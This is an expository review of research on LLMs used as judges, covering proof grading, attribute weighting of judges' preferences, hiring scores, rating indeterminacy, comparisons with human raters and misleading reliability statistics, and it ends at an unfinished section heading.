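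The researchers then ran each judge 16 times on every solution and took the most common grade. This hardly changed the average excess, which was now 1.38 points for Gemini and 2.15 for Kimi. Using several different judges can help if their biases differ, but, as Feng and colleagues point out, averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share.

A judge's bias can also depend on the subject. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues collected 272 university-level problems and had five AI models write proofs. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, and seven LLM judges graded the same proofs using rubrics that the experts had revised. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average grade was 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, Grok 4's was 0.15 lower, apparently because it penalised proofs for leaving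 out routine steps that experts are happy to skip. Biases like these could put two models in the wrong order if they do their best work in different fields.

Opposite errors can also make a poor judge look accurate. Gonzalez and colleagues counted a grade of 0.9 or more as a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, the closest of the seven judges. Yet DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. For every 1,000 proofs, that works out as follows:

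| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 594 | 83 | 677 |
| Experts fail | 128 | 195 | 323 |
| Total | 722 | 278 | 1,000 |

The judge passed only 45 proofs too many overall, but it disagreed with the experts on 211. Its kappa comes to about 0.50.

Comparing individual grades is a stricter test than comparing totals. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, took each human grader in turn and tested whether an LLM judge agreed with the remaining graders about as well as that person did. GPT-5.4 mini passed this test for three of five graders on one group of solutions and for none on another.

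### How well judges grade single proofs

GPT-5.2 Pro was the best judge overall in Gonzalez and colleagues' study. Its grades for single proofs correlated with the experts' grades at 0.69, but it passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a more detailed, stricter rubric, which penalised proofs for relying on advanced theorems without deriving them, made little difference to the correlation, which was 0.67.

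Judges do better when they have a reference solution and only need to decide between pass and fail. Grayzel (2026) tested this in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, using 200 proofs from Luong and colleagues' collection. Four of the five judges agreed with the experts on 84% to 88% of the proofs (kappa about 0.65 to 0.72), but a judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%.

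A judge's price had surprisingly little effect on how often it agreed with the experts. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, graded all 200 proofs for $0.32 and agreed with the experts on 87.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $32.45 and agreed on 85.5%. The gap is within the margin of error, and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs. The expensive judges were somewhat better at ranking proofs by quality, so they may still be worth the money when partial credit matters.

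Grayzel suggests that a judge has less to work out when it is given a reference solution, and cites a 2026 study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap judges without a reference were about 10% less accurate than expensive ones. This fits what Krumdick and colleagues found with finance questions.

Grayzel also combined three cheap judges on the full set of 1,000 proofs. When all three had to accept a proof for it to pass, about one in seven of the proofs that passed was still incorrect. When two votes were enough, about one in four was incorrect, but fewer correct proofs were rejected. Requiring all three votes makes sense if accepting an incorrect proof is worse than rejecting a correct one.

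Ospanov and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because their judges graded the same 48 solutions with and without a reference. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of four points counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one. Two human experts reached 0.76 with each other. Every judge stayed below 0.70 with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best judge reached only 0.53 without them.

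On average, though, the extra material raised the weighted kappa by just 0.06, and some smaller models, including GPT-5 mini, did worse with it. These models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up instead. A model has to understand a reference proof to use it, whereas almost any model can compare two numbers.

The researchers got better results by changing the procedure. In their method, MABGrader, a model first writes a case for each grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair the cases are, rating the promising ones more often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average excess from 1.38 points to 0.34. But the method relies on the reference solution and marking scheme, so it can't help a judge that has neither.

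The 48 solutions cover only six problems, and people planted the errors, which may be easier or harder to find than natural mistakes. The problems had also been public since 2025, so some of the judges without a reference may have seen solutions during training.

### Research-level proofs

In research mathematics, there may be no reference proof. The Ramanujan Challenge, which ran from July to August 2026, asked the public to prove formulas involving constants such as π. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports how three LLM judges (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) graded 137 of the submitted proofs. The judges had to rate each proof as correct, partial or having major issues.

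The judges agreed with the human experts 66.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Always giving the most common verdict would have produced 39.4% agreement. Sonnet did best, at 73.7%. Taken together, the three judges accepted about 12% of the proofs that the experts had not rated correct and did not accept 28% of the proofs that the experts had rated correct.

So these judges were more likely to reject a good proof than to accept a flawed one, the opposite of what Gonzalez and colleagues found. The models, problems and grading scales differed between the two studies, so it's hard to say why.

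Sorani and colleagues also gave the judges an AI-written summary of each submission, with a list of possible problems. The summaries made the judges stricter but not more accurate. They accepted fewer flawed proofs but rejected 36% of the correct ones, and overall agreement fell to 63.3%.

The expert verdicts have weaknesses too. Only one person evaluated each part of a submission, using AI summaries and OpenAI's Codex. If an AI summary caused both the expert and the judge to miss the same gap, they would agree and both be wrong. Sorani and colleagues didn't analyse verdicts from larger models, which might have done better.

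### Finding a mistake and pricing it

Some disagreements between LLM judges and experts are about how many points to deduct for a mistake. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two cases in which an LLM judge identified a student's key error but still gave too many points. The judge tended to give generous scores when the solution looked plausible or reached the right conclusion, while the experts insisted on the steps the rubric required.

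*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found the opposite tendency in a proof-based computer science course at an American university. OpenAI's o3-mini graded 30 student submissions using the instructor's solution and a rubric. It gave the same grade for solution quality as a graduate teaching assistant in 67.3% of cases, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other in 86.7%. On the last of the problem's five linked parts, o3-mini agreed with the graduate assistants in only 33.3% of cases.

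The model often found a real mistake but took off more marks than the assistants did. It also penalised students for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's. Its comments were still useful. When other assistants compared feedback from all the available sources, they ranked the model's first in 28 of 81 cases and the graduate assistants' first in 25. This was a small study of a single assignment, and o3-mini is an old model.

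A sensible way to use such a judge is to have it point out possible errors and let a person assess them. This also suits the nurse's protocol, because a clinician can check a flagged dose in a minute, whereas a score of 7 out of 10 gives them nothing to check. The clinician would still need to read the rest of the protocol, because the judge may have missed something.

### What a proof checker can settle

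Mathematicians can avoid much of this by writing the statement and every step of the proof as code in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones.

But someone still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, in Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem about differences could therefore pass the checker but mean something its author didn't intend. Lean also lets users assume a fact as an axiom or mark a step as unfinished, so a file can run without containing a complete proof.

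Both problems came up in the Ramanujan Challenge. Experts rated the Lean code correct in none of the submissions where it contained such gaps or added axioms, but in 58% of the other submissions that used Lean. One of the challenge's two open conjectures received four Lean submissions. One was a complete and correct proof, one proved only part of the result, and two had major problems and did not state the conjecture itself in Lean.

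Checking a formal proof therefore means reading the definitions, the assumptions and the final statement, which takes far less time than reading the whole argument. An LLM could do that reading, but it would again be judging without an answer key. The three judges in the challenge were easier to fool with code than with written proofs. They accepted about 30% of the code that the experts had found incomplete or flawed, although much of this code was ordinary computer algebra, not Lean. Summaries and automatic test results cut that share to about 15%.

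Formal checking also requires a claim that can be stated with complete precision. A medical protocol depends on facts about drugs and patients that no proof checker can confirm, so a clinician still needs to read the protocol.

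## How judges weigh criteria when no answer is uniquely right

Suppose a hospital has two finalists for a ward manager's job. Applicant A has more experience, and applicant B writes better. Two LLM judges read both applications and agree on both points, but one recommends A and the other recommends B. They disagree only about how much experience should count relative to writing, and no answer key can settle that.

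The hospital would still want to know why its judges disagree. If one of them misread an application, the hospital needs a better judge. If both read the applications correctly and weighed them differently, the hospital has to decide what it wants from a ward manager. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two causes on a very large scale.

### Comparing attributes, then weighting them

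The researchers had each of 21 LLM judges choose the better response in 50,013 pairs of chatbot responses from 17 public datasets. In separate calls, each judge also compared the two responses on 87 attributes, such as specificity, humour, warmth and factual accuracy. Here it had to pick the response with more of the attribute, which isn't always the better one.

The judges made each comparison twice, once with the responses in each order. Cao and colleagues counted a comparison only if the judge picked the same response both times.

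They then looked for the weights that best predict each judge's overall choices from its attribute comparisons, using a logistic model:

P(judge picks A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here d₁ is +1 if A has more of the first attribute, −1 if B does, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent answer. The weight w₁ is how much that attribute counts towards the choice, and it can be negative, as it usually is for harmfulness. The constant b is any leaning towards A or B that the attributes don't explain. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 50%.

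The hospital's two judges might have these weights, with b = 0:

| | Weight of experience | Weight of writing | Sum | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 | 69% |
| Judge 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 | 31% |

Both judges make the same comparisons (+1 for experience, −1 for writing) but reach opposite verdicts. The model records only who has more experience, so a ten-year lead counts the same as a one-year lead.

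The weights describe a judge's choices, but the model may make those choices in a way quite different from what the weights suggest. The weights correctly predicted about 82% of the choices on pairs left out of the fitting.

### Different winners, similar comparisons

Cao and colleagues left the two smallest models out of their main comparison because those models mostly picked whichever response came second. Among the other 19, two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners.

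In one pair, a user asks for the best home workout routine. One response lists exercises, and the other explains that the best routine depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor or trainer. Eleven judges preferred the list and eight preferred the cautious response. All 19 found the list more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the cautious response more insightful.

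People, too, can agree on how two answers differ but disagree on which is better. Seven people compared two answers about which kind of stand mixer to buy, and all seven agreed on which was more concise and which more vivid. They split three to three on the better answer, with one undecided. Across 21 such cases, the raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so we can't tell from them how often people disagree this way.

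The weights were also stable for each judge. When the researchers fitted them separately on two halves of the data, each judge's two sets of weights correlated at 0.91 to 0.99, after a standard correction for using half the data. Different judges' weights correlated at only 0.61 on average. If all the judges had shared one set of weights, estimation error would have lowered this correlation only to about 0.94.

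Google's Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. This was true even when Cao and colleagues fitted both models' criterion weights to the same set of attribute comparisons.

### What the 85.9% leaves out

The 85.9% depends heavily on which comparisons are counted. When two judges chose different winners, both gave consistent answers on only 22% of the attribute comparisons. The rest include attributes that barely apply, such as humour in two serious replies, but also cases where a judge changed its answer when the replies were shown in a different order.

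With only one reading of each comparison, judges who picked different winners agreed on attributes less often, with agreement falling to 69.5%. Across all pairs, judges in this setup agreed on attributes about as often as on winners (76.5% and 76.7%). So the judges agree about clear differences between responses, but not about attributes in general.

The judges also agreed less on some of the attributes that matter most. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate in only 64.2% of the comparisons that counted, and on final-answer correctness in 66.0%. Guessing would give about 50%. Final-answer correctness had the second-largest average weight of all 87 attributes, after harmfulness. Many split verdicts may therefore come from factual disagreements in which one judge is wrong.

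This is partly a selection effect, because correctness counts for so much that judges that disagree about it will often choose different winners. Across all pairs, judges agreed on final-answer correctness 88.1% of the time.

Conversely, a judge might rate a response as more accurate because it prefers that response overall, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for this in essay scoring and found that a judge's scores for different traits were still correlated after allowing for the quality of the essay, with an average correlation of 0.26 across 12 LLM judges. One group of human raters showed almost no halo effect, and another showed about as much as the LLMs. Cao and colleagues asked about each attribute in a separate call, which may reduce the effect but can't rule it out.

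A weighted sum of criterion scores also describes some judges poorly. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring how much of a judge's overall verdict can be explained by its own scores on the stated criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports figures on this measure from 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 74% for GPT-4o mini. Someone who gives a judge five criteria could therefore get an overall score that depends mostly on something other than those criteria.

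*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that LLM judges put style above factuality and safety. This can be true even though Cao and colleagues' study, which used newer models, found large weights on harmfulness and correctness. If a judge can't tell which response is correct, d is 0 for correctness, so correctness doesn't affect the verdict however large its weight, and attributes such as formatting may decide it.

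### The same judges on correctness and on preference

Two of the 17 datasets make a useful contrast. In JudgeBench, the collection by Tan and colleagues, the label marks the answer that is objectively correct. In Arena-Expert, it marks the answer that a person preferred on LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots. These are the percentages of labels that some of the judges matched with their own verdicts, before any change to their weights:

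| Judge | JudgeBench (correctness) | Arena-Expert (preference) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 90.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.9 | 59.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| Average of all 21 | 73.2 | 59.6 |

The judges saw each pair in only one order, so the JudgeBench figures aren't comparable with Tan and colleagues' own scores, which required the right choice in both orders. The test sets had 154 and 449 pairs, so small differences between judges mean little.

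Kimi K3 scored 34 points higher than Llama 4 Scout on correctness, but the two were level on preference. The preference labels probably limit how well any judge can score, since a model that is so much better at finding the right answer should be at least somewhat better at judging expert-level questions.

Suppose 60% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and the label records one person's vote. A judge that always picks the more popular answer will match 60% of such labels. It can't do better without knowing something about the person who voted.

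People often disagree on some questions, such as which of two arguments is more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people making this comparison agreed only 56.0% of the time. An LLM judge matched the majority of the human raters 72.0% of the time, so it predicted the majority's choice better than one rater predicted another's.

People can disagree about a pair of answers without preferring opposite ones. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Some labels in preference datasets may therefore come from people who barely preferred one answer to the other.

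Disagreement among human raters also doesn't explain every error. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) compared conversation turns on which only two of five people gave the same rating with turns on which three or four did. The LLM judge's agreement with the most common rating was 0.34 on the first group and 0.38 on the second. If human disagreement were the main problem, we would expect a bigger difference between the groups.

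A judge may also lack background that the human raters share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges came closest to human scores when the rubric described something visible in the text. They seemed to match them less well when a score depended on outside knowledge, such as how well English learners usually write. Similarly, an experienced recruiter knows what a typical application for the post looks like, but a judge can't learn that from the word "strong" in a rubric.

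So Kimi K3's 59.0% isn't good evidence of how well or badly it judges preferences. An evaluator would need several people's votes on each pair to find out.

### Changing the weights

Once the attribute comparisons are separate from the weights, an evaluator can keep the comparisons and replace the weights. Cao and colleagues call this reweighting. They fitted new weights to each dataset's labels instead of the judge's own choices, and tested them on pairs they had set aside. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

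Some of that gain is less useful because it comes from RM-Bench, where agreement rose from 65.05% to 94.44%. In the RM-Bench pairs the researchers used, the right response was plain and the wrong one was longer and more heavily formatted, so the new weights could have raised agreement largely by penalising length and formatting. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points.

Reweighting has an advantage over fine-tuning (further training of the judge itself) when labels are scarce. With 256 labelled pairs from each dataset, reweighting performed better on all four judges tested, but with all the available labels, fine-tuning performed better on three of them.

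On Arena-Expert, reweighting raised the average only from 59.6% to 60.2%, though Kimi K3 rose from 59.0% to 62.4%. If the judges had scored badly there because they had the wrong priorities, better weights should have helped more. The small average gain may be because different voters wanted different things, or because the right weights change from question to question, which reweighting can't capture because it uses one set for the whole dataset.

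Reweighting lowered scores on JudgeBench, from 73.2% to 70.9% on average and from 93.5% to 80.5% for Kimi K3. Replacing a judge's verdict with a sum of attribute comparisons loses some of the judge's ability to work out the right answer. An evaluator should therefore avoid reweighting where answers are either right or wrong and the judge is already good at telling which.

Even where reweighting helps, someone has to choose which labels to fit. In the Nectar dataset, whose labels come from AI, choosing the wordier response matches the label 79% of the time. In PPE Best-of-K, where many labels depend on correctness, it matches only 27% of the time. The same judge could therefore increase its agreement with the labels by learning to reward length on Nectar and to penalise it on PPE Best-of-K. Cao and colleagues point out that comparing responses more accurately doesn't settle whose standards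 a judge should follow.

### The weights in a hiring score

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) estimated how much weight a judge gives each criterion when scoring job candidates. The researchers work for Malt, a freelance marketplace. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers, covering every combination of attributes such as skills, experience and daily rate, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each pair out of 10 for the developer's chance of being hired.

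A simple weighted sum explained 90% of the variation in the scores. That is partly because the profiles differed only in the attributes on the list, whereas real résumés differ in many other ways. These are some of the average changes in score compared with a candidate who fits the project well:

| Difference from the well-matched candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
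| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| More experience than required | +0.07 |

By these weights, a developer with enough experience but the wrong skills would score about 1.5 points more than one with the right skills but too little experience. Only some clients would agree with that ranking, and nobody at the client's company chose it.

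Gemini also marked developers down for charging less than the client had offered, sometimes with the explanation that a low rate could indicate limited experience. That inference may be sensible, or it may penalise a good developer who needs work quickly. The penalty for inexperience was also bigger on large companies' projects, and skills and reputation carried more weight on remote projects.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested only one model and didn't have recruiters score the same profiles, so they can't tell whether the weight the model gives each criterion matches what recruiters want. But an employer could use the same method to find out how its own screening software weighs criteria.

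The hospital could go further and ask its LLM judges only to compare the two applicants on each criterion, then apply its own weights. Its managers would first have to agree on how much experience should count relative to writing. They could avoid this by fitting the weights to past hiring decisions, but the weights would then reflect the priorities of whoever made those decisions, including any the managers would now reject.

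## Testing a judge when human raters disagree

The usual way to test an LLM judge without an answer key is to compare it with people. Say the hospital wants a judge that can spot covering letters that exaggerate. It asks five managers to answer yes or no for each of 100 old letters. It then reduces the five answers for each letter to a single label, normally the majority's answer, and reports the judge's agreement with these labels as a percentage or a kappa.

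This works well when the managers agree. But when three say yes and two say no, the letter gets the same "yes" label as if all five had said yes. A judge that labels the letter "no" matches two of the five managers, but it loses as much credit as if it had matched none.

The label also depends on who happened to be asked. If 60% of all managers would say yes to a letter, the chance that at least three of five randomly chosen managers say yes is

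10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

so a different five would produce the opposite label about a third of the time.

The hospital could keep the three-to-two split and compare the judge with that. But the split still wouldn't show how sure each manager was.

### One answer or every reasonable answer

A three-to-two vote that the letter exaggerates could mean that three managers are certain it does and two are certain it doesn't. It could also mean that all five think it could go either way, and each ticked a box because the form required an answer.

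In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. Most rating forms use forced choice, which requires exactly one answer. The researchers suggest instead asking each rater for a response set, which contains every rating the rater finds reasonable. A rater torn between yes and no would tick both.

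The evaluator then works out what share of raters accepts each answer. If four of the five managers accept "yes" and three accept "no", the shares are 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1 because some managers ticked both. The judge answers the same question several times. If it accepts "yes" in 50% of its runs and "no" in 90%, its squared error on this letter is

(0.8 − 0.5)² + (0.6 − 0.9)² = 0.18

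Guerdan and colleagues recommend averaging this error over all items and choosing the judge with the lowest average. They compared this measure with several that use forced choices. Some, such as kappa, compare single labels. Others compare the whole distribution of votes, which distinguishes a three-to-two split from a unanimous vote but doesn't show whether a rater was torn between options or certain.

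### How two judges can change places

Suppose the hospital wants a person to review every letter that could reasonably be called exaggerated. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the managers all agree about each letter. They find that 20 letters clearly exaggerate, 50 clearly don't, and 30 are borderline. They consider both answers reasonable for the borderline letters, but if they have to choose, they give the applicant the benefit of the doubt and say no.

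Two judges answer both versions of the question:

| Letters | Managers' forced choice | A chooses yes | B chooses yes | A accepts yes as reasonable | B accepts yes as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clear exaggerations | yes | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| 30 borderline | no | 0 | 20 | 6 | 28 |
| 50 clearly fine | no | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Judge A's forced choices match the managers' on 98 letters (20 + 30 + 48) and judge B's on 76 (18 + 10 + 48), so A scores much higher on the usual test.

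But the hospital needs to flag both the 20 clear exaggerations and the 30 borderline letters. If it flags every letter for which a judge accepts "yes", A handles 74 letters correctly (20 clear exaggerations, 6 borderline letters and 48 others) and B handles 91 (18, 28 and 45). A misses 24 of the borderline letters and B misses 2. B lost the usual test mainly because it decides doubtful cases the opposite way from the managers.

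If the hospital wanted to predict what its managers would write on a yes-or-no form, A would still be the better choice. The right measure depends on how the hospital plans to use the verdicts.

### How much worse the usual test can be

Guerdan and colleagues tried this with nine commercial LLMs and 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They considered using a judge to filter out unwanted text and to estimate how common a quality is. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by the response-set measure.

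One task was to rate the fluency of news summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked best on a standard measure of judges, but its estimate of how many summaries were fluent was off by 28 percentage points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The models also treated doubtful summaries very differently. After choosing "not fluent", some would also have accepted "fluent" about 10% of the time, and others 53% of the time.

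The 31% is a worst case and rests partly on assumptions. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so nobody knows what else the human raters would have accepted. The researchers tried a range of possibilities, based on how the LLMs behaved. When they assumed that people rarely accepted a second answer, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as theirs. They also defined good performance in terms of response sets, which favours a measure built on them. Their study shows that the usual test can lead to a poor choice of judge, but we don't know how often this happens with real raters.

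Fixing the problem need not take much work. Guerdan and colleagues got almost the full benefit by using both kinds of rating for only 100 items and estimating the rest. They also recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option wherever possible. For example, the hospital could tell its managers what to do with a borderline letter.

### Comparing the judge with a second person

The best argument for LLM judges starts from the fact that people disagree too. Without a judge, the hospital would probably have one manager read each letter, and a second manager would often reach a different verdict. No manager could match every label, so it would be unfair to reject the judge for failing to do so. On this view, the judge is good enough if it agrees with the managers as well as another manager would.

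Rubin and Grissom (2026) provide the figures for such a comparison in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*. They asked aspiring school principals in Tennessee to choose between two applicants for a teaching job. One had excellent results but drew complaints from parents for being too strict, and the other was popular but had weaker results.

Trained people and six LLMs scored 141 of the written answers. They rated how convincing the reasoning was and recorded which applicant the writer preferred and which of six priorities the writer seemed to have, such as academic achievement or fit with the school's culture. Each LLM scored every answer ten times with each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the rubric, the second added examples, and the third also explained why each example deserved its score.

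Rubin and Grissom measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between scorers and from chance. These are some of the results:

| Scorer | Prompt | Reasoning | Preferred applicant | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with each other | | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
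| Claude Sonnet 4 | Rubric only | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| | Explained examples | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | Rubric only | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| | Explained examples | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | Rubric only | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| | Explained examples | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Rubric only | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| | Explained examples | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

When the prompt included explained examples, all six models beat the human figure on the preferred applicant, which most writers state outright. On reasoning, no model reached the human figure with any prompt. All six also scored reasoning higher than people did, with averages between 3.12 and 3.38 out of 5, compared with 2.88.

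The prompt made a large difference to some models and hardly any to others. Including examples with explanations raised GPT-4o's agreement on reasoning by 0.22 but GPT-5's by only 0.03. An employer can't assume that a result for one model, prompt or trait will hold for another.

The comparison with people is slightly biased in favor of the models. The human figures compare individual scorers with each other, whereas each model's figure compares the average of its ten runs with the average human score. Averages contain less noise, so they tend to agree more closely.

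A rough correction is possible if we assume that two people scored each answer. Set the variance of one person's scores for priorities at 1, of which 0.56 reflects the answers and 0.44 is noise. Averaging two people halves the noise, which gives a variance of 0.56 + 0.22 = 0.78. The agreement between a third person and that average is then the shared variance divided by the mean of the two variances:

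0.56 / ((1 + 0.78) / 2) ≈ 0.63

By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4 identifies priorities about as well as a third person, or slightly better. The same correction raises the human figure for reasoning from 0.79 to about 0.83, which puts the models further behind. It raises the human figure for the preferred applicant to about 0.89, but the best models still score higher.

Rubin and Grissom also suggest that people need to score only 8% to 30% of the answers to get an estimate within 5% of the full-sample figure. That seems optimistic, because they averaged the results of 50 random samples of each size, and an evaluator who draws only one sample could be much further off.

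### What agreement with people can't show

When people agree less with each other, their agreement is an easier standard for a judge to meet. Given examples with explanations, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with people more closely on reasoning (0.74) than on priorities (0.69), but it exceeded the agreement between people only on priorities, because they agreed so little there. If the managers answered at random, their agreement would be around zero and almost any judge would match it.

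People can also agree and be wrong. If the managers and the judge all give credit for confident prose, their scores will agree closely but give the hospital little information about who can run a ward. Rubin and Grissom make no claim about validity and didn't test whether the principals with the best scores went on to hire better teachers. Recruiters' ratings, when used as a standard for hiring, have the same weakness.

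Even if a model agrees with human raters as often as they agree with each other, its biases can affect more people. If ten managers split the applications equally, one manager's dislike of long letters affects a tenth of the applicants, while a model judging all the applications would apply the same dislike to every applicant.

### An exam that GPT-4o marked far too generously

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join it take an exam in which they write a judgment on a set of facts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three AI models write judgments for the 2025 exam, and the official committee marked them. GPT-4o marked them as well, with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis in front of it. In this table, each cell gives the committee's mark and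 then GPT-4o's:

| Marks for | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (out of 20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (out of 30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (out of 30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Language and style (out of 10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total, including logic (out of 100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

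The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three judgments and GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. GPT-4o's totals also covered a range of only 5 points, while the committee's covered 29.

Rating indeterminacy can't explain a gap this large. The committee found citations of provisions that don't exist or didn't apply to the case, and a lawyer can check for such errors. The marks for language depend much more on taste, and that is where GPT-4o came closest to the committee on two of the three judgments.

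Having the correct analysis didn't save GPT-4o from these errors, just as a reference solution didn't help some smaller models to grade Olympiad proofs.

The study covers only three judgments and one LLM judge, a 2024 model. It reports only the committee's joint marks, so we can't tell how much its members disagreed. A second committee would probably have given somewhat different marks, but would very likely not have given 85 to Bielik's judgment, which contained no substantive legal interpretation.

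Karp and colleagues add that the judgments looked legally sound at first glance, even to the committee, and that the faults appeared on closer reading. If the researchers had compared GPT-4o with people who only skimmed the judgments, its marks might have seemed reasonable. Comparing with a second person is therefore useful only if that person has the knowledge and time to do the job properly.

### Consistent verdicts can still be wrong

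Expert raters are expensive, so some evaluators use statistics that need no human labels. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which comes from exam research. It applies to checklists of yes-or-no items and is high when answers that satisfy one item also tend to satisfy the others. For K items with an average correlation of r between them, it is roughly

KR-20 ≈ Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

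*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether KR-20 indicates how good a judge is. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, and so knew which items each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them.

KR-20 was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. The correct verdicts had an average correlation of 0.098 between items, so the formula gives 0.98 / 1.882 ≈ 0.52. A perfect judge would therefore have received the same mediocre score, and it would be a mistake to read 0.52 as Haiku's reliability.

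Haiku got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong, almost always by being too generous, and KR-20 does not show these errors. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

The coefficient depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations that all had a 4.72% error rate, Zhu got values from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only the answers. A judge might therefore look consistent on the hospital's full pile of applications and inconsistent on a shortlist of similar candidates, even though its error rate is the same.

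Repeated mistakes can raise KR-20. Haiku's errors clustered in particular questions and answers, and its coefficient was 0.52. If it had made the same number of errors at random, the coefficient would have been about 0.47.

Two other statistics had similar problems. At pass marks of four to seven items, Haiku's pass-or-fail decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time. At the same pass marks, even a perfect scorer got only 0.54 to 0.68 on the "dependability index" and 0.75 to 0.85 on "Livingston–Lewis accuracy". Both statistics are legitimate, but they don't measure how often a judge's decisions are right. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, for example, estimates whether an answer's result would stay the same with a different selection of checklist items.

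Zhu used only one judge and artificial answers, but the main argument is mathematical and doesn't depend on either. When one judge follows one prompt, there is no comparison that could separate the judge's errors from differences between the answers. Zhu recommends calculating each statistic for the correct verdicts too, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects. The hospital can't do that for "strong communicator", but it can for items with a definite answer, such as whether a résumé mentions intensive care.

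### How far to trust a single verdict

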